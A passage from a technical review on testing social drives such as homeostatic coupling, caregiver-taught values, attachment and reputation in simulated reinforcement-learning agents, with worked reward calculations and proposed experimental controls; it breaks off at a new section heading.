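In the gate example, agent A earned half a point whenever B ate, whether or not B was hungry. A drive closer to sympathy would respond to B's need, so the environment has to give B needs. In food-sharing worlds, each agent has a store of energy that runs down, and at least one agent can choose between eating and feeding a partner. These worlds are small enough that a researcher can often work out by hand what a selfish agent should do, which makes it easier to tell a social drive from an environment payoff that produces the same behaviour.

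### A reward for returning to balance

An agent's distress *D* measures how far a homeostatic need, such as energy, is from its set point. (The literature calls *D* the agent's "drive", but "distress" avoids confusion with a social drive.) The reward at each step is proportional to the fall in distress:

*r*ₜ₊₁ = β(*D*ₜ – *D*ₜ₊₁)

The positive constant β only sets the scale of the reward. If β is 1 and a meal lowers distress from 3 to 1, the agent earns 2 points, and it loses them if its distress returns to 3. If later rewards aren't discounted, the total for an episode is β times the drop in distress from start to end. A well-fed agent therefore earns nothing for staying well fed.

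Coupling adds a share of the partner's distress to the agent's own:

*D* = *D*(self) + *w* × *D*(partner)

With *w* = 0.5, an agent that relieves its partner of 2 units of distress earns 1 point.

### Yoshida and Man's three worlds

Yoshida and Man (2025) based the simplest world in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. A "Possessor" has food, and a "Partner" can do nothing. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, high energy drops to low with probability 0.1, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can eat the food, which makes its own energy high, or pass it, which does the same for the Partner. If either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row, the world resets.

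They trained the Possessor under four conditions, with *w* = 0.5 wherever there was coupling:

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Coupled | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | yes | no | much the same |
| Affective | no | yes | passed food often, whether or not the Partner was hungry |
| Full | yes | yes | passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry |

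Both agents survived for long only when they were coupled. The result was the same in two larger worlds. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents roamed an open field, and an occasional accident left one of them unable to move until the other brought food.

Real capuchins may behave more like the affective agents. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* reports that capuchins let a companion take some of their food whether they had just seen that companion eat a food it liked more or one it liked less.

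### How strong the coupling has to be

In the simplest world, distress is the negative logarithm of a state's desirability. Yoshida and Man set the desirability of high energy to 0.95 and of low energy to 0.05, so distress is about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one.

Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, it is sure to stay fed, but the Partner stays hungry. If it passes the food, the Partner is fed and the Possessor has a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry. The expected distress after one step is:

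- Eat: 0.05 + 3.00*w*
- Pass: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 + 0.05*w* = 0.345 + 0.05*w*

Passing is better when 2.95*w* > 0.295, or *w* > 0.1. The desirability values cancel out, so the threshold equals the probability of becoming hungry. The Possessor accepts a 10% risk of hunger to end the Partner's hunger for certain, so it only needs to care more than a tenth as much about the Partner as about itself.

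The same calculation for the other starting states gives very different thresholds:

| Possessor | Partner | Passing is better when |
|---|---|---|
| fed | hungry | *w* > 0.1 |
| fed | fed | *w* > 1 |
| hungry | hungry | *w* > 1 |
| hungry | fed | *w* > 10 |

At *w* = 0.5, an agent that looks one step ahead should pass only when it is fed and its Partner is hungry. The full agents came close to this. An affective agent cannot see the Partner's state, so it has to guess. If it is fed, passing is worthwhile once the chance that the Partner is hungry exceeds one in nine (about 11%). That chance is 10% one step after the Partner was certainly fed and 19% after two, so the agent would pass food about every third step. The trained agents also took later steps into account, so they need not follow this schedule exactly, but the calculation shows why an agent that cannot see hunger feeds its partner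 too often.

### Learning to read a partner's hunger

In the earlier experiments, the simulator gave coupled agents the Partner's true energy. Yoshida and Man then gave each agent an outward expression, five numbers that a fixed random network computed from its energy. Both agents had the same network. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expression.

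In the row of squares, fully coupled agents that learned to decode expressions kept the pair alive for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average. Pairs with uncoupled agents lasted 300 to 370 steps, with or without a trained decoder. Fully coupled agents with an untrained decoder, whose readings were essentially arbitrary, still reached about 1,150 steps, which Yoshida and Man could not fully explain. Because of this result, helping alone is not good evidence that an agent reads its partner correctly.

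The agent cannot make itself more comfortable by learning to misread its Partner, because the decoder is trained only to recover the agent's own energy. The agent also cannot look away, because the Partner's expression is always part of its input. A world where agents could look away would be a harder test of the same drive.

### Sanyal's agent and its lesions

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) repeated the comparison with an agent that doesn't learn. A hand-written planner simulates possible sequences of actions and picks the one predicted to leave the agent in the best internal state. The coupling strength, here called λ, corresponds to *w*.

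In the one-step version, the agent has a single piece of food and an energy of 0.55, while its partner has an energy of 0.20. An exact calculation shows that the agent switches from eating to passing at λ ≈ 0.91. This is about nine times the threshold derived above, because the food is worth much more to this agent. Eating leaves it with 0.79 instead of 0.54, and passing leaves the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. Whoever gets the food gains 0.25, so the agent has to care almost as much about its partner as about itself before it passes. A coupling strength is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the environment it was measured in.

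In the longer version, the agent fetches food from one end of a corridor and carries it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. With coupling, it delivered the food at step 9 of 18. It ended with an energy of 0.605 rather than 0.745, and the partner ended with 0.27 rather than 0.02. Without coupling, the agent ate the food itself, even when it had access to the partner's energy.

Sanyal then damaged the coupling in specific ways, which neuroscientists would call lesions. Switching the coupling off ended the helping in both worlds, and so did feeding it an incorrect value for the partner's energy, which shows that the agent needed the correct signal, not just an extra one. A sham lesion, which followed the same procedure but damaged nothing, left the helping intact. Sanyal repeated each condition with 64 random seeds and got identical results, but this only confirms that the program contains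 no hidden randomness.

The most useful result for testing drives came from varying how fast the agents used energy and how much they gained from food. When energy was easy to maintain, the agent helped at every tested coupling strength (λ) from 0.25 upwards. When it was moderately or very hard to maintain, the agent never helped, even at λ = 1. The drive was present in all these conditions, but a researcher who tested only the harsher corridors would have seen no sign of it.

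### How a reset can imitate a drive

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) explains in an appendix that, in its simplest world, the episode ends for both agents if the Partner starves. This gives a selfish Possessor no reason to share, because the reward depends on changes in distress and a well-fed agent has nothing to gain from a longer life. The uncoupled agents faced the same reset and kept the food.

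A small change to the reward makes selfish agents share. Suppose the Possessor has no coupling and simply earns 1 point for each step after which it is fed. Episodes last at most 2,000 steps and the Partner starts out fed. The expected totals are roughly:

| What the Possessor does | Partner's death resets the world | Possessor carries on alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always eats | 20 | 2,000 |
| Passes food every other step | 1,900 | 1,900 |
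| Passes food just before the Partner starves | 1,990 | 1,990 |

If the Possessor always eats, the Partner becomes hungry after about ten steps and starves ten steps later. With the reset, a selfish agent does far better by keeping the Partner alive, but without it the agent does best by never sharing. In biologists' terms, the reset gives the Possessor a stake in the Partner. *Cooperating to show that you care* describes an organism with such a stake as helping because the other's survival benefits it, without needing anything in return for the help itself.

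The last row also suggests how to recognise a selfish helper. Such a helper waits until the Partner is about to starve, which leaves the Partner hungry nearly half the time. A coupled agent with *w* above 0.1 would feed the Partner as soon as it became hungry. A test should therefore record how long partners stay hungry as well as whether they survive.

A reset can also hide a real drive. Suppose the agent is coupled with *w* = 0.5 but loses points at every step equal to its current distress. Even if both agents were always fed, it would lose about 0.077 points a step, or 154 over a full episode. If it lets the Partner starve, it loses only about 16, because the reset stops further losses. The agent would therefore do best to let the Partner die, even though the researcher built concern for the Partner into its reward function.

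Researchers who train agents to imitate experts have run into the same bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents given a positive reward at every step stayed in each test world until time ran out, without learning the task. *DERAIL* (2020) offers a simple check for this bias using two tiny worlds where the agent can end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one world and –1 in the other, so a learning method biased towards long or short episodes does well in one and badly in the other.

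### Repeated meetings and shared networks

Selfish agents may also help because they will meet again. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In a single round, defecting always earns more. This can change if the game continues indefinitely and the partner cooperates until it is betrayed, then always defects. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, betrayal earns 2 points once, while steady cooperation earns a total of 1 / (1 – γ), which is more when γ is above 0.5.

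When a game is repeated, selfish agents can benefit from cooperating, but learning agents often fail to discover this. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) note in *Best Response Shaping* that standard agents trained for their own reward usually learn to always defect, even in the repeated game.

They are more likely to find it if they share a network. Programmers often train many agents with one set of weights because it is faster. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied two selfish learners that choose their actions from a single table of values. After a round in which they did the same thing, both look up the same entry and usually choose the same action again. They therefore mostly compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and see few betrayals. Bertrand and colleagues proved that such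 learners can move from constant defection to stable cooperation if they start with optimistic enough expectations and give enough weight to the future.

Some training methods effectively create a social drive. Aghajohari and colleagues proved that, in a symmetric game, updating the shared weights by crediting both copies' actions with one copy's reward is equivalent to training each copy on the sum of both rewards. That is a social drive with *w* = 1, even though nobody wrote it into the reward function. Sharing weights does not have this effect if the program credits each copy only with its own reward.

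Shared weights can also suppress cooperation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents with a single network to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more. Dividing the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, consistently reduced the problem.

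Yoshida and Man's agents shared weights in the open field, where they could also rescue each other repeatedly. Together, these features were not enough to produce helping, because the uncoupled agents had both and did not help. But the features may have made helping easier for the coupled agents to learn. Training the same agents with separate networks would show whether the coupling works without shared weights.

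### Controls

Each of these explanations suggests a change to the world or the training:

| What may imitate or hide the drive | Control |
|---|---|
| The partner's death ends the episode | Let the agent carry on alone for the same number of steps |
| A reward or penalty at every step | Reward only changes in distress |
| The partner may return the favour | Use a partner that cannot act, or a new and unrecognisable one each time |
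| Shared weights | Give each agent its own network and credit it only with its own reward |
| Helping brings company or another benefit | Keep the partner apart after the help |
| Helping is impossible or too hard to learn | Check that a hand-written agent can do it |

Hiding the help from the partner also rules out returned favours. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* points out that help based on a stake works even if the recipient never notices it. Help that continues when nobody can notice it could therefore come from either a stake or a social drive, and letting the agent outlive its partner would separate the two.

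Researchers should run each control with two agents that are identical except that only one has the candidate drive. In the variant with the reset, both agents would keep the Partner alive, so comparing survival would show no effect of the drive even if it worked perfectly. Without the reset, only the agent with the drive has a reason to share.

Sanyal's sudden lesions do not transfer directly to agents that learn. In Sanyal's planner, the coupling influences every decision, so switching it off changes behaviour immediately. In Yoshida and Man's affective condition, the Partner's energy influences only the reward. If learning has stopped, removing the coupling changes nothing, because the trained network no longer uses the reward. A researcher would have to let the agent keep learning without the coupling and see whether it gradually stops helping.

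Animal researchers have long faced similar problems. In well-known experiments, rats opened a door to free a trapped cagemate, perhaps out of concern or because they wanted company. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* reports that when Silberberg and colleagues released the trapped rat into a separate area, the free rat took significantly longer to open the door. Their rats were also new to the task, because the rats in the original control conditions had already been through the main one and might have opened the door from habit. For the same reason, simulated agents should be trained in the control world from the start instead of being moved there after training elsewhere.

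*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* argues against the company explanation. Rats given an anxiety-reducing drug no longer freed their cagemates but still opened the same kind of container to get chocolate. This resembles switching off the coupling while leaving the necessary skills intact. The paper also describes an experiment in which rats opened a door for a companion in a pool of water but not for one in an empty pool. The two sets of findings support different explanations, and company could well add to a motive that comes from distress.

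### Does coupling build the result in?

An obvious objection is that an agent rewarded for its partner's relief will of course help its partner. Putting the coupled distress into the reward formula gives

*r* = β × (fall in own distress) + β*w* × (fall in partner's distress),

so Yoshida and Man's coupling is a reward for the partner's relief, whatever its biological inspiration.

Sanyal replies that the planner contains no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress changes the agent's own internal state, and the planner scores only that state. But one of the four quantities it scores is the coupled distress itself, with a weight of –0.4. The partner's distress therefore enters the score with a weight of –0.4λ, which is hard to tell apart from a welfare term. The lesions show that helping depends on this connection, but they do not rule out that the connection is just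 a reward for the partner's relief.

A better reply is that a test of a candidate drive is supposed to build the drive in, to show what the agent does with it. These experiments had several possible outcomes, and the results were not obvious from the formula for coupling. Coupled agents fed their partners indiscriminately when they could not see their partners' hunger, did much worse with an untrained decoder, and did nothing for their partners when staying alive took too much energy.

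The objection is stronger against the claim that observing another's need is not enough. In Yoshida and Man's simplest world, eating is always best for an uncoupled agent, so knowing the Partner's state could not have given it a reason to share. Sanyal acknowledges that removing the coupling also removes the only way the partner's state could affect the planner's choice, and that observing need might support helping in richer systems. In the variant with the reset, for example, a selfish agent that sees its partner's hunger can use it to decide when to share.

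### Aintelope and the Food Sharing benchmark

The Aintelope project began in 2022 as a volunteer effort to test Byrnes's ideas more directly. Its members collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. They planned to show first that a few instincts could shape one agent's behaviour, and later that they could make a group prosocial. The *aintelope project update*, which covers the work up to early 2024, describes a simulated savanna, agents with several instincts at once and experiments to speed up learning, but reports no results on prosocial behaviour.

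One of them later published a set of small test worlds in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), partly with funding that came through Aintelope. Most of the worlds have a single agent, which must avoid dangers, keep its food and water within bounds or leave enough food to grow back, depending on the world. In the Food Sharing world, two agents depend on one square of food, and only one can eat at a time. An agent earns a cooperation score whenever it lets the other eat.

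Every agent gets that score regardless of its drives, so it is an environment payoff. Even so, standard learning algorithms did not learn to share when the layout changed between episodes. They averaged between –82 and –90, compared with –87 for random actions and 41.5 for hand-written rules. The choice of network again made a large difference with a fixed layout, where one algorithm reached –3.6 with separate networks but only –43.9 with a shared one.

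The hand-written rules show that sharing is possible in this world, so the failures come from learning. A researcher could adapt the world to test a social drive by removing the cooperation payoff and coupling half of the agents to their partners' hunger. It would be sensible to first find a training method that scores well with the payoff still in place, because an agent that cannot learn to share even for points is unlikely to reveal much about a social drive.

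## Caregivers whose feedback ends: dependence, attachment and learning over years

In the food-sharing worlds, the rewards for sharing stayed in place throughout the experiment. But a child's caregivers praise and scold for some years, and then the child has to carry on without them. If praise was the only reward for a behaviour, an ordinary learning agent has no reason to keep it up once the praise stops.

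### Keeping a reward after its source has gone

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, studied this problem in a small world where the caregiver leaves halfway through. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard description of a world in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. To this they add a switch *P*, which is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, and a social reward *R*ₛ that the caregiver can give only while *P* is 1. The agent tries to maximise

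*U* = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ,

where *R*ₑ is the environment payoff. The second term is a simple social drive, because the agent values the caregiver's approval for its own sake.

The agent moves on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward and none for turning. When it reaches a green square, the caregiver gives it 0.4 points and a new grid appears. The caregiver is present for 6,000 episodes of 20 steps and absent for the next 6,000.

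While the caregiver is there, the agent gains more from a walk of up to eight steps than it loses by taking them (8 × 0.045 = 0.36). After the caregiver leaves, every step forward is a loss, and the agent does best by turning on the spot. The ordinary agent learned to reach the green square, but its performance fell rapidly to zero once the caregiver left. The remaining reward trained it to stop walking, so this wasn't forgetting in the usual sense.

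A second agent had an additional neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and the agent's action. When the caregiver left, these predictions *R*ᵢ took the place of the real reward:

*U* = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ + (1 – *P*) × *R*ᵢ

This agent went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped in unfamiliar grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner raised agents in grids with one obstacle, then let them learn for 6,000 episodes among five obstacles with no caregiver. These agents did significantly better than copies that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as well as agents that the caregiver still rewarded. Predicting the reward is easier than earning it, because the reward model only has to recognise success, while the agent has to plan a route. The model can therefore give useful rewards in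 a new grid before the agent can navigate it well, and those rewards can retrain the agent. A test that freezes its agents, as Melting Pot does, would not detect this improvement.

In a version about helping, a boulder blocks a second player's path to the green square. Only the learner can pick up the boulder, and the caregiver rewards the learner when the second player arrives. After the caregiver left, the agent with a reward model kept clearing the path in new grids, and the agent without one stopped.

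### What the agent has learned to value

The method fails if the upbringing is too short. With a twelfth of the usual data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often because it had found loops that its faulty reward model scored highly. Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the drawbacks of one more piece of feedback would outweigh its benefit. A designer could estimate that point by removing the caregiver from copies of an agent at different ages.

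A learner can draw the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the learner as soon as it moves the boulder, and the learner would then come to value moving boulders. Praising it when the second player reaches the green square is better but still ambiguous, because every second player in the study wanted to get there. The learner may therefore value seeing a player on a green square, whether or not the player wants to be there.

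A researcher could test the difference between Sympathy Reward and the reward model by adding a player that keeps trying to reach a blue square. An agent with Sympathy Reward would have a reason to help if it recognized the player's goal. The reward model probably wouldn't give the agent a reason to help, because it was trained only on examples in which green squares were rewarded.

The switch *P* also limits the reward model to learning from what the caregiver gave while present. If the model had kept learning and treated the caregiver's absence as a reward of zero, it would have learned to assign green squares no value. The researchers thus protected a childhood desire from later evidence, using a switch that nobody provides for a real child. Byrnes considers such protection as one option for AI.

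### How comfort becomes an expectation

The caregiver in that study only supplies numbers and cannot feed or comfort the learner. Attachment theory, which the British psychoanalyst John Bowlby developed from the 1940s onwards, deals with an infant's need for such care. An infant depends on others for survival, and Bowlby held that it innately seeks closeness to a caregiver when it is hungry, hurt or frightened. Because it stays helpless for so long, it does this many times, and from the caregiver's responses it builds an "internal working model", an expectation about whether the caregiver will help. According to *The Emergence of the Disorganized/Disoriented (D) Attachment Classification, 1979–1982*, Bowlby predicted that infants would protest at separation because separation is a natural cue for danger.

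The separation test described earlier, Mary Ainsworth's Strange Situation, also records how much infants explore. Secure infants explore readily while the caregiver is there. Avoidant infants keep exploring and ignore the returning caregiver, although several studies have found that their heart rate rises. Ambivalent infants stay preoccupied with the caregiver and are hard to console. Disorganised infants, a fourth group, behave in contradictory ways, such as approaching and then suddenly retreating.

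Cittern, Nolte and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivators of attachment under active inference*, simulated how one kind of infant could develop the first three patterns. The infant is under stress and chooses between approaching the caregiver, approaching in a guarded way that dampens the caregiver's effect on it, and staying away. The caregiver attends to it with probability *q*. A full approach lowers the infant's stress by 2 if the caregiver attends and raises it by 2 otherwise. For a guarded approach the figures are 0.75 and 0.9, and staying away changes nothing. The average benefits are:

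- Full approach: 2*q* – 2(1 – *q*) = 4*q* – 2
- Guarded approach: 0.75*q* – 0.9(1 – *q*) = 1.65*q* – 0.9
- Avoidance: 0

On these figures alone, the infant should approach fully if *q* is above 0.5 and otherwise stay away. A guarded approach is never best. But the model uses active inference, a theory of the brain in which an action is also worth something if it reduces uncertainty. Approaching reveals whether the caregiver is attending, while staying away reveals nothing. If the infant looks one step ahead, the information is worth –*q* ln *q* – (1 – *q*) ln(1 – *q*), which is largest when the caregiver is least predictable. Adding it to both kinds of approach gives:

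| Caregiver's responsiveness | Full approach | Guarded approach | Avoidance | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.93 | 0.91 | 0 | full approach |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0 | guarded approach |
| 0.1 | –1.27 | –0.41 | 0 | avoidance |

The simulated infants planned over several steps and had to learn *q* from experience. At first they all expected their caregiver to attend half the time, so they approached. Over 500 episodes, they settled into full approach, guarded approach or avoidance, depending on which of the three caregivers they had. Infants with the least responsive caregiver went through a phase of guarded approach before settling into avoidance. Cittern and colleagues suggest looking for such a phase in real infants.

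Like Harlow's isolated monkeys, the avoidant infants had the same innate preferences as the others. Their avoidance could continue after a caregiver improved, because an infant that stays away gets the same result whether or not the caregiver would have attended to it, and so has little chance to discover the change.

### Models in a room and on a table

In *Human attachment as a multi-dimensional control system*, Gagliardi (2022) simulated a child and mother as two points moving around a square room, with toys in one corner and things that interest the mother in the opposite one. Gagliardi treated avoidance and ambivalence as separate dimensions and set the child's level of each before the simulation started. As avoidance increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of the child's time spent exploring rose from a little over 10% to almost 95%.

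Ambivalence, by contrast, had little effect on the average distance between mother and child, but it changed who chased whom. The mother chased the child at the lowest level of ambivalence, and the child chased the mother at the highest. Recording only distance would have missed this change, so a test should also record who approaches whom.

Because the levels were set in advance, this model can't show how care produces them. Matching the textbook descriptions is also a fairly weak test. *Beyond Anxiety and Avoidance* (2026) proposes a model of adult attachment and two other tests for it. The first is whether researchers can repeatedly measure the model's variables in people, and the second is whether the model gives researchers more information than simpler methods do.

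*Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* describes a small humanoid robot learning to recognise toys on a table. New objects raised its arousal, and when this was high, the robot looked for a person. Seeing a face or feeling a touch on the head calmed it. The calming effect wore off faster in a "needy" version of the robot than in an "independent" one. At a crowded table, the needy robot took 170 seconds to make a trip that took the independent one 140, but it learned the objects more thoroughly.

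The researchers then wrote a rule that made the robot needier when a person answered its calls and more independent when nobody did. The robot adapted as intended in five runs with an experimenter as caregiver. A robot that seldom calls may therefore need little comfort or may have adjusted to being ignored, and an observer could not tell which by counting its calls.

### What makes attachment testable

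*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding whether a person is attached to a robot. Most can be adapted for simulated infants. The tie has to last, separation has to cause distress, and the person has to prefer this partner to a matched alternative. The person also has to seek the partner out under stress and explore more readily when the partner is available. Time spent together is not enough, and Khan and Blagrove cite an early study in which infants did not reliably become attached to whoever did most of their routine care.

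A world for testing attachment therefore needs, at a minimum, a need that the infant cannot meet alone, a caregiver that it can tell apart from others, and repeated separations and reunions. The energy store of the food-sharing worlds would serve as the need if the infant could not reach the food itself. An infant that can feed itself may never have to learn whom to rely on. None of the four models has everything on the list:

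| Model | Need that only a caregiver can meet | Distinguishable caregiver | Separation and reunion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and Kleiman-Weiner | none | no, the caregiver is only a reward | one departure, no return |
| Cittern and colleagues | relief from stress | only one caregiver exists | the infant starts each episode at a distance |
| Gagliardi | care | only one caregiver exists | no, both stay in the room |
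| Robot at the table | partly, as arousal also falls with learning | no, any face or touch gives comfort | periods in which nobody responds |

One of the tests can be controlled unusually well in simulation. Biologists cannot make two animals identical, but, as Khan and Blagrove note, researchers can duplicate an artificial partner and then transfer or withhold its memories. A simulated infant could choose between its caregiver and a copy that looks the same but has no memory of the infant. If it preferred its own caregiver, the cause would have to be a change that their shared history had made in the caregiver's behaviour.

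Distress at separation is harder to interpret. Khan and Blagrove warn that people may be upset at a robot's silence only because a tool has stopped working. A simulated infant might likewise miss its caregiver only as a source of food. To measure how much of the distress comes from losing the food, researchers could raise a control group with an equally reliable feeding machine and then remove the machine.

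Even a clear case of attachment would not be evidence of concern for the caregiver, because in all these models the infant seeks relief from its own distress. Attachment may determine whom an agent with Sympathy Reward regards as a friend, but to find out whether the agent cares about that friend, the researcher has to create a situation in which the caregiver, rather than the agent, is in need.

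### Twenty years in a week

A simulated infant needs many rounds of distress and comfort within its developmental horizon, the time an agent lives and learns without a reset. Most models provide little time for them. At one decision per second, the 240,000 steps in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's two phases would take about 67 hours, and Cittern and colleagues' 500 four-step episodes would take 33 minutes. Both are far shorter than a human childhood.

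Byrnes roughly estimates how quickly a brain-like AI could live through such a period. A chip that switches every 0.5 nanoseconds is about ten million times as fast as a neuron, whose timing he guesses is accurate to about 5 milliseconds. Even if programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at using parallel processing, the AI would run 10,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000 times as fast as a person. Twenty years of experience would then take 7.3 days. Byrnes stresses that the real speed-up could be much lower or higher.

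Time with people does not speed up. If a life lasts *L* hours, *H* of them with a live human, and the rest runs *S* times as fast as real time, the whole upbringing takes

*T* = (*L* – *H*) / *S* + *H*.

Twenty years is about 175,000 hours. If the agent spends 1,000 of them with a person, less than 0.6% of its life, the other 174,000 take 174 hours to simulate. The live hours still take 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks even if people work in shifts around the clock. The total is about 49 days, 85% of it live interaction. A faster computer would hardly help, because the total time *T* can never be less than the live hours *H*.

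A team that didn't rely on people would finish almost seven times sooner, and it would save the same amount of time on every failed attempt. This is one reason Byrnes hopes an AI could learn mostly from watching videos, which can be sped up.

He also suggests letting several copies of the AI talk to different people at once and then merging what they learn. Ten copies would need only 100 hours for the same amount of conversation, which would cut the total to about 11 days. That might work well for lessons but seems less suitable for attachment, because each copy would spend only a tenth of the time with its own caregiver, and the merged agent would have ten caregivers. Simulated caregivers that run at the agent's speed could provide most of the daily care, with people checking on the agent at intervals.

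Fast simulators do not automatically make long lives possible. If an agent makes one decision per simulated second, running its life a thousand times faster than real time requires 1,000 decisions per real second, one after another. SocialJax and similar programs get much of their speed from running thousands of worlds at once, which gives a researcher many short lives instead of one long one.

### Networks that stop learning

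A long upbringing is useful only if the agent can still learn towards the end of it and still remembers what it learned at the start. Catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, might erase what the caregiver taught the agent. Loss of plasticity makes the network less and less able to learn anything new.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three changes that can cause a network to lose plasticity: some units stop responding to any input, the connection weights grow, and the internal features become largely redundant. These changes do not always occur together. The survey reports that in tests of continual learning by Dohare and colleagues, standard deep networks lost all their plasticity within a few million updates. For comparison, a child's roughly 88,000 waking hours before adulthood would contain 317 million decisions at one per second.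 An agent that updated its network once every ten decisions would make about 32 million updates in that time.

Early experience can also have too much influence, a problem researchers call primacy bias. Many agents learn by repeatedly replaying stored experiences. The store is almost empty at first, so they replay the earliest experiences more often than later ones and may overfit to them.

Unpredictable surroundings seem to worsen plasticity loss. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents lose plasticity mostly early in training and that noise speeds up the loss, although in the hardest settings the main problem was unstable estimates of future reward. A world full of other learning agents is similarly hard to predict.

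Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent's own randomness also significantly affects how much plasticity it loses under PPO. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used PPO too, though with a few discrete actions instead of continuous movements. A candidate drive that changes how much an agent explores could therefore also change how well the agent learns later, whatever the agent has come to value.

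Current remedies include periodically resetting parts of the network, changing its architecture, and continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing units that contribute almost nothing. *SingularClip* (2026) also mentions penalties that hold the network's outputs close to their initial values. However, a reset may erase what the caregiver taught, and during a long absence, continual backpropagation might replace units that matter only when the caregiver is present.

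*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) instead preserves a neighbourhood of related policies so that the agent can recover after new learning disrupts one of them. The paper also points out that a network's internal representations drift as it learns, which makes earlier experience harder to use even if the agent replays it. This drift could be a particular problem for social drives, because a drive that responds to the learned pattern for "my friend is hurt" may stop working if the pattern shifts but the drive's connection to it stays the same.

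The simplest remedy may be to change the world slowly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) shows that networks can keep their plasticity when their surroundings change gradually, and notes that most earlier studies switched tasks abruptly. The caregiver in the value internalization study also left abruptly, but the formal set-up would allow the caregiver to visit less often over time, which would be closer to how children gain independence.

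### Critical periods by accident

A critical period is a stretch of development in which experience has unusually lasting effects, such as the hours in which a gosling learns what to follow. A network that loses plasticity develops something similar even if no one intended it, which complicates any experiment on early care.

Suppose a simulated infant has an unresponsive caregiver at first and a responsive one later, but avoids both. Its early expectation that caregivers won't respond may have become permanent. It may instead be avoiding the new caregiver so consistently that it never learns what that caregiver is like, or its network may be unable to learn anything new.

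To test the second explanation, the researcher could place the infant beside the new caregiver many times, so that it receives comfort without having to ask. To test the third, the researcher could give the infant an unfamiliar puzzle unrelated to caregivers and compare its progress with an untrained network's. If the infant learns the puzzle as fast as the untrained network but still avoids the caregiver after being comforted many times, the early neglect is the more likely cause.

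## Reputation and gossip among learning agents

A simulated infant learns what to expect of its caregiver from its own experience. In a larger society, an agent also meets others it has never dealt with, and may have to rely on what third parties saw or heard. Reputation can make kindness benefit the agent who shows it, because strangers may help an agent that has helped others. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. It is a confound for Approval Reward, the drive to be thought well of, because an agent that likes approval for its own sake may behave just like one that only wants the benefits of a good reputation.

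### When a good name pays

The standard model is the donation game. In the version in Nowak and Sigmund (1998), *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, each round randomly picks a donor and a recipient. The donor can help by giving up *c* points so that the recipient gains *b* points, where *b* is larger than *c*. The two will almost certainly never meet again, so the donor cannot expect the recipient to repay the favour. Each player has an image score, which starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. A player with strategy *k* helps anyone whose score is at least *k*. Players leave offspring in proportion to their points. In one run with 100 players, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the strategy *k* = 0 had replaced all others after 166 generations, although each player took part in only 2.5 interactions per generation on average.

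Helping pays only if others find out about it. Suppose that everyone else refuses known defectors and gives strangers the benefit of the doubt. A player that refuses to help saves *c*. With probability *q*, the next potential donor knows about the refusal and withholds *b*, so refusing costs *qb* on average. Helping is therefore better when *qb* > *c*, or

*q* > *c* / *b*.

If *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, players have to know their partner's reputation more than 60% of the time. This is harder in large groups. When about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over the long run with 20 players, but only 18% with 100.

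Nowak and Sigmund also tried strategies that depended on the player's own score. When everyone knew every score, the most common strategy was to help only while one's own score was below 1. When onlookers saw only some of the acts, the most common limit rose to 4, because players had to help more often to be sure that others learned of some of it. An experimenter could look for the same pattern in learning agents. An agent that helps until its reputation is secure and then stops is probably acting strategically, unless its drive for approval also weakens as it gains approval.

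### How to refuse a defector

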